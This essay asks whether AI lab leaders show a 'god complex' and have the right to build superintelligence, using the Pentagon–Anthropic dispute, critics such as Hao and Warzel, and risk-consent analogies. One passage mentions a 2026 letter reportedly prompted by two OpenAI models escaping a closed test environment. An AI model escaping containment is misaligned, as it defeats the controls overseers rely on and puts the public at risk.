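In 1964 the magazine Fact asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, though they had never examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to give a professional opinion about a public figure they haven't examined.

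The same caution makes sense for AI executives, because outsiders mostly see them raising money, recruiting staff or talking to journalists, all of which reward big claims. Suppose that 5 in 100 chief executives are severely narcissistic and that 90% of those five talk about transforming civilisation. If half of the other 95 talk the same way because investors like it, only about 9% of the executives who talk this way are severely narcissistic (4.5 out of 52). An employee who has seen how an executive reacts to losing arguments over ten years has much better evidence, but may be biased by a grudge.

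### Does any one person matter that much?

Thinking you are important isn't grandiose if it's true. At most a few hundred people decide what the frontier labs build and when they release it. Some of their choices have affected the whole industry, as when other labs followed Anthropic's scaling policy with similar policies of their own.

The history of invention suggests that AI developers should be more modest about their individual importance. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. AI seems to work the same way. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. If Altman had chosen another career, somebody else would probably have built something like ChatGPT, perhaps a year or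 two later.

These arguments are compatible. One person can't do much about whether AI acquires a particular ability, but may have a lot of influence over how carefully a company tests it, who gets to use it and what rules governments adopt. So a founder who claims that AGI would never arrive without him is probably exaggerating, but he may not be if he claims to influence how it is introduced.

According to The Week, Jasmine Sun wrote that Amodei seems to believe both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on Anthropic building it before less responsible competitors do. On this view, he has little power to stop the technology but enormous power to make it safe. The combination is awkward because, although it could be true, it is also very flattering for the head of an AI company to believe.

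### Who gave them the right?

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the companies to colonial empires. In her account, they take resources that aren't theirs, such as the writing and art they use as training data. They rely on badly paid workers, including Kenyans who earned about $2 an hour or less to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter out such material. They also employ so many of the leading researchers that they control much of what the public knows about AI. And each presents itself as a good empire that must grow strong enough to defeat an evil one.

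Hao acknowledges that the companies haven't used the open violence of colonial empires, which is a large difference. More than a billion people also use AI voluntarily, but they can consent only for themselves, not for the artists whose drawings went into the training data or the people who would die in a catastrophe.

The promise of AGI can also make other people's objections seem petty. The AI Now Institute calls it "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI was the better bet. People can justify almost any harm by pointing to a technology that might solve everything, and those who are harmed don't get to decide whether the bet is a good one.

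Charlie Warzel, writing in The Atlantic, attacked the claim that AI is inevitable. The Week summarises his argument that the industry's leaders hold everyone hostage by warning that a slowdown would bring down the economy, and quotes his reply that people "still have a right to self-determination". He has a point even if AI is very hard to stop, because the public can still help decide how to prepare for it. Leaders who say there is nothing to decide are in effect making those decisions themselves.

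Coxon made a similar objection when he resigned. He called entering the final stage of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack", according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. He added that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way. His remark about Slack contains a separate objection, which Stanciuc spells out, that private companies should not make this decision alone. Even a company with excellent evidence for its plan would still be deciding for everyone else.

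In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he disliked hearing heads of AI companies talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and that it was dangerous to think of companies as shaping the world on their own. This is a good warning, and no critic prompted it. But Nitasha Tiku reported that he often tells his staff about a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. He may mean this as a warning too, though Anthropic's founders have also kept control of the company for themselves.

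The labs' leaders have also asked governments to regulate their companies. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI down, which Fortune (2026) describes as a request for US government support after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Someone with a god complex would be unlikely to ask for oversight. But asking for regulation commits the companies to little until there is a specific bill, and they have opposed some of those bills.

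Anthropic and OpenAI also consulted the public in 2023, but neither asked the participants whether it should build superintelligence. Anthropic helped about 1,000 Americans draft principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI.

### The "God complex" dispute

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of people seeing opposite qualities in the same act. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

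In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and wrote that AI can now assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the country might one day need autonomous weapons, but considered current models too unreliable. He also accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

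Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". He wrote that Amodei wanted "to personally control the US Military" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig praised "a beautiful act of integrity and principle" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to take the same position as Amodei.

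The day after Amodei's statement, an interviewer asked him why Americans should trust the head of a private company with such decisions. He replied that a company may choose what it sells and that the government could buy from someone else, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). He also said Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably. But he agreed the arrangement was "not tenable in the long term" and said Congress should set the rules.

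The interviewer objected that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is changing too fast for them or for Congress to keep up. The interviewer asked how Congress would ever catch up if AI kept changing this fast. Amodei said there was "only catching up once", which is not convincing, because a law that suits this year's models may not suit next year's, and then a company would again be deciding until Congress caught up.

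Michael's description of the refusal doesn't fit what Amodei did. Amodei limited his own company's conduct by declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon remained free to go elsewhere. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's punishing Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). But a refusal comes closer to a veto when the buyer has no good alternative, and Amodei said military officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to 12 months or more, though he offered to keep supplying it until they could switch.

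Michael later made a better argument that didn't depend on Amodei's character. According to Semafor, he said on a podcast that if Claude had a "policy bias" from its makers' values, he didn't want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons, though Boeing could use it for commercial jets. A military can reasonably worry that a tool might work less well on tasks its maker dislikes.

Two courts then considered, under different laws, whether the government could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She wrote that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and that they had based their risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the company's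 technology worked.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

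Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the company's supporters included the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. Foretek (2026) also reported, in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, that a think tank aligned with President Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat from AI. That argument is awkward for Anthropic, which has said publicly that its technology could be catastrophic. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

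Neither ruling settles who should decide. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed Lin's decision. But he didn't want Americans' privacy to depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company, and he blamed Congress for leaving them in that position. The newsletter Nonzero credited Amodei with courage but warned readers not to treat him as a "paragon of virtue".

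Michael may have aimed his accusation of a god complex at the wrong decision. Amodei kept his company out of something when he refused the Pentagon. The decision to build superintelligence would be better evidence of a god complex at an AI lab, because training a more powerful model, as Anthropic does, exposes everyone to a risk that the company's own staff consider serious, and almost no one exposed to it has had a say.

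### Being right doesn't give you permission

A surgeon may be right that a dangerous operation is a patient's best chance, but she still needs the patient's consent. Knowing more than other people is a good reason for them to listen to you, but it doesn't entitle you to accept a risk on their behalf.

Nobody can ask eight billion people for consent, and drivers and power stations also endanger strangers. Societies deal with such risks by licensing the activity, making someone pay for the damage and limiting how large the risk can be. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out to more than 1% a year, over 100 times that limit. His figure covers the whole AI industry rather than one company, and he thinks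 current models pose little risk, but no regulator would license a chemical plant whose safety chief gave such an estimate for the industry's future.

The best defence of the labs is that they are more like rescuers than surgeons, who need consent. If a careful company makes a catastrophe less likely by joining the race, it reduces everyone's risk, and we don't expect a passer-by to ask permission before pulling someone out of a river. But several companies have each decided that they are the best one for the job, and all of them expect to get rich. A passer-by should also hand over to the lifeguards when they arrive, so a company that wants us to see it as a rescuer should accept rules that can stop it even when it disagrees.

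Governments have more right to make such rules, but may understand the technology less well. In the Pentagon dispute, the elected leaders and appointed officials with legal authority misunderstood the technology, by Lin's account, while Anthropic understood it but had no mandate. A single government's approval also wouldn't be enough, because an American president can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Chile.

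The public may be able to understand AI well enough to help decide how it is developed. In 1976, Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Many biologists thought the subject was too difficult for the public. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for about seven months and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. A city can't do this for a danger that crosses borders, but the Cambridge residents managed to understand the science.
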